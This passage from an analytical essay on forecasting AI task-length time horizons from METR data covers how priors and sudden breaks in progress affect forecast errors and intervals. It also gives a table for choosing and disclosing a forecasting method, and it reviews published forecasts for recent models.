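The benefit also depends on the forecast horizon. With ten observed gains and a correct prior mean, the typical error for the next gain falls only from 0.35 to 0.34 doublings, because most of that error comes from the scatter of single gains. For the total of the next ten gains, it falls from 1.48 to 1.26 doublings (own calculations).

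### A break after the last observation

Suppose that a new training method arrives just after the last record and raises the average gain by 0.5 doublings. No past gain reflects the change, so every estimate based on them is now too low by 0.5 on top of its earlier error. The same comparison then gives these typical errors (own calculations):

| Gains | No prior | Prior mean correct before the break | Prior 0.2 too high before the break | Prior 0.2 too low before the break |
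|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.384 | 0.628 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.570 |
| 30 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.475 | 0.530 |

With ten times as many gains, the error of the forecast made without a prior falls by only 6%. Even unlimited data from before the break would leave an error of 0.5.

Now that progress has sped up, the prior that was too high for the past gives the most accurate forecast. That forecast is more accurate with three past gains than with thirty, because a longer record moves the estimate closer to the old average. This only helps a forecaster who had a reason to expect faster progress. One who expected a slowdown, and so chose the lower prior, forecasts less accurately than with no prior.

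The same is true of the METR forecasts. If a break had put Opus 4.6 one doubling higher, at 24 hours, all five errors in its column would have grown by one doubling. None of the 80% intervals reaches 24 hours. The widest interval, from the line that starts at GPT-4, is wide because the line fits badly, not because it allows for breaks.

A forecaster can allow for a break in an interval by giving the break a probability and a size. This example uses the normal model with the prior and assumes that a break would add one doubling. One change in seven years, the rate suggested by the arrival of reasoning models, gives a 3% chance of a break within 73 days. This raises the upper end of the 80% interval from 9.3 to 9.7 hours. The highest rate consistent with that single change, one every 15 months, gives a 15% chance and an upper end of 11.9 hours, a few minutes below the measured value (own calculations).

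Even a well-calibrated 80% interval can miss most breaks, because it leaves 10% of the probability above its upper end, and a break with a 3% chance can fall entirely within that 10%. A forecaster worried about breaks should also report a higher percentile, or give a separate forecast for the case where a break occurs.

Breaks can also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the current doubling time at about 3.5 months and expected it to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, because its author, like Hilton, thought the boost from reinforcement learning was temporary. The author also considered it possible that AI tools would speed progress up further. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon after one year would be about 129 hours at the faster rate and 39 hours at the slower rate (own calculation). A line fitted to the 2024 and 2025 records would give a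 forecast near 129 hours, with an interval that doesn't account for the slowdown the author expected.

### Choosing a method and reporting the forecast

The table below follows from the error formulas and the coverage limits, not from which method came closest to Opus 4.6. "Few" means fewer than about nine gains, the minimum needed to get an 80% interval by resampling.

| Gains | Process | Prior | Method favoured | What to disclose |
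|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Stable | Trusted | Normal model with the prior | The prior's source, mean and width, and the forecast without it |
| Few | Stable | Doubtful | Straight line, with an interval adjusted for the small sample | The start date, and forecasts from other reasonable start dates |
| Many | Stable | Either | Resampled gains, drawn with their waits | The rule for counting records, and the highest coverage the list allows |
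| Few or many | Changing | Trusted, including its view of future breaks | A model with a break or a drifting growth rate | The assumed chance and size of a break, and the result without one |
| Many | Changing | Doubtful | Recent gains with more weight, beside several trend shapes | The weights, and each shape's forecast on its own |
| Few | Changing | Doubtful | Separate scenarios instead of one interval | The assumption that separates the scenarios, and why their probabilities are uncertain |

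The fourth row requires the forecaster to trust the prior about the future as well as about past growth, and the few known changes in training methods offer little support for doing so.

Readers of any forecast need to know the test version, the date the forecaster collected the data, and the rule for deciding which models count. In the METR example, changing only the version changes the gain to be predicted from 1.3 to 1.4 doublings, and a forecaster who waited until METR added GPT-5.2 on 4 February would have started from 352 minutes instead of 293.

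The forecast should also say which errors its interval includes. METR put Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and wrote that "we mean those error bars". A forecaster who starts from the central figure as if it were exact ignores that range.

Donahue's forecast for Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of open reporting. Donahue published it on 7 April 2026, before METR's evaluation, with the data for all 19 models and a list of weaknesses. Donahue predicted about 16 hours from the model's benchmark scores. One version gives a 90% range of 14.5 to 21.5 hours, calculated by refitting the line to random subsets of the models. That range shows how much the prediction depends on which models are in the fit, but leaves out the scatter of individual models around the line.

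METR then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is consistent with the forecast, but equally consistent with a forecast of 40 hours. Anyone who publishes a forecast should therefore state in advance how to score a result that is only a lower bound.
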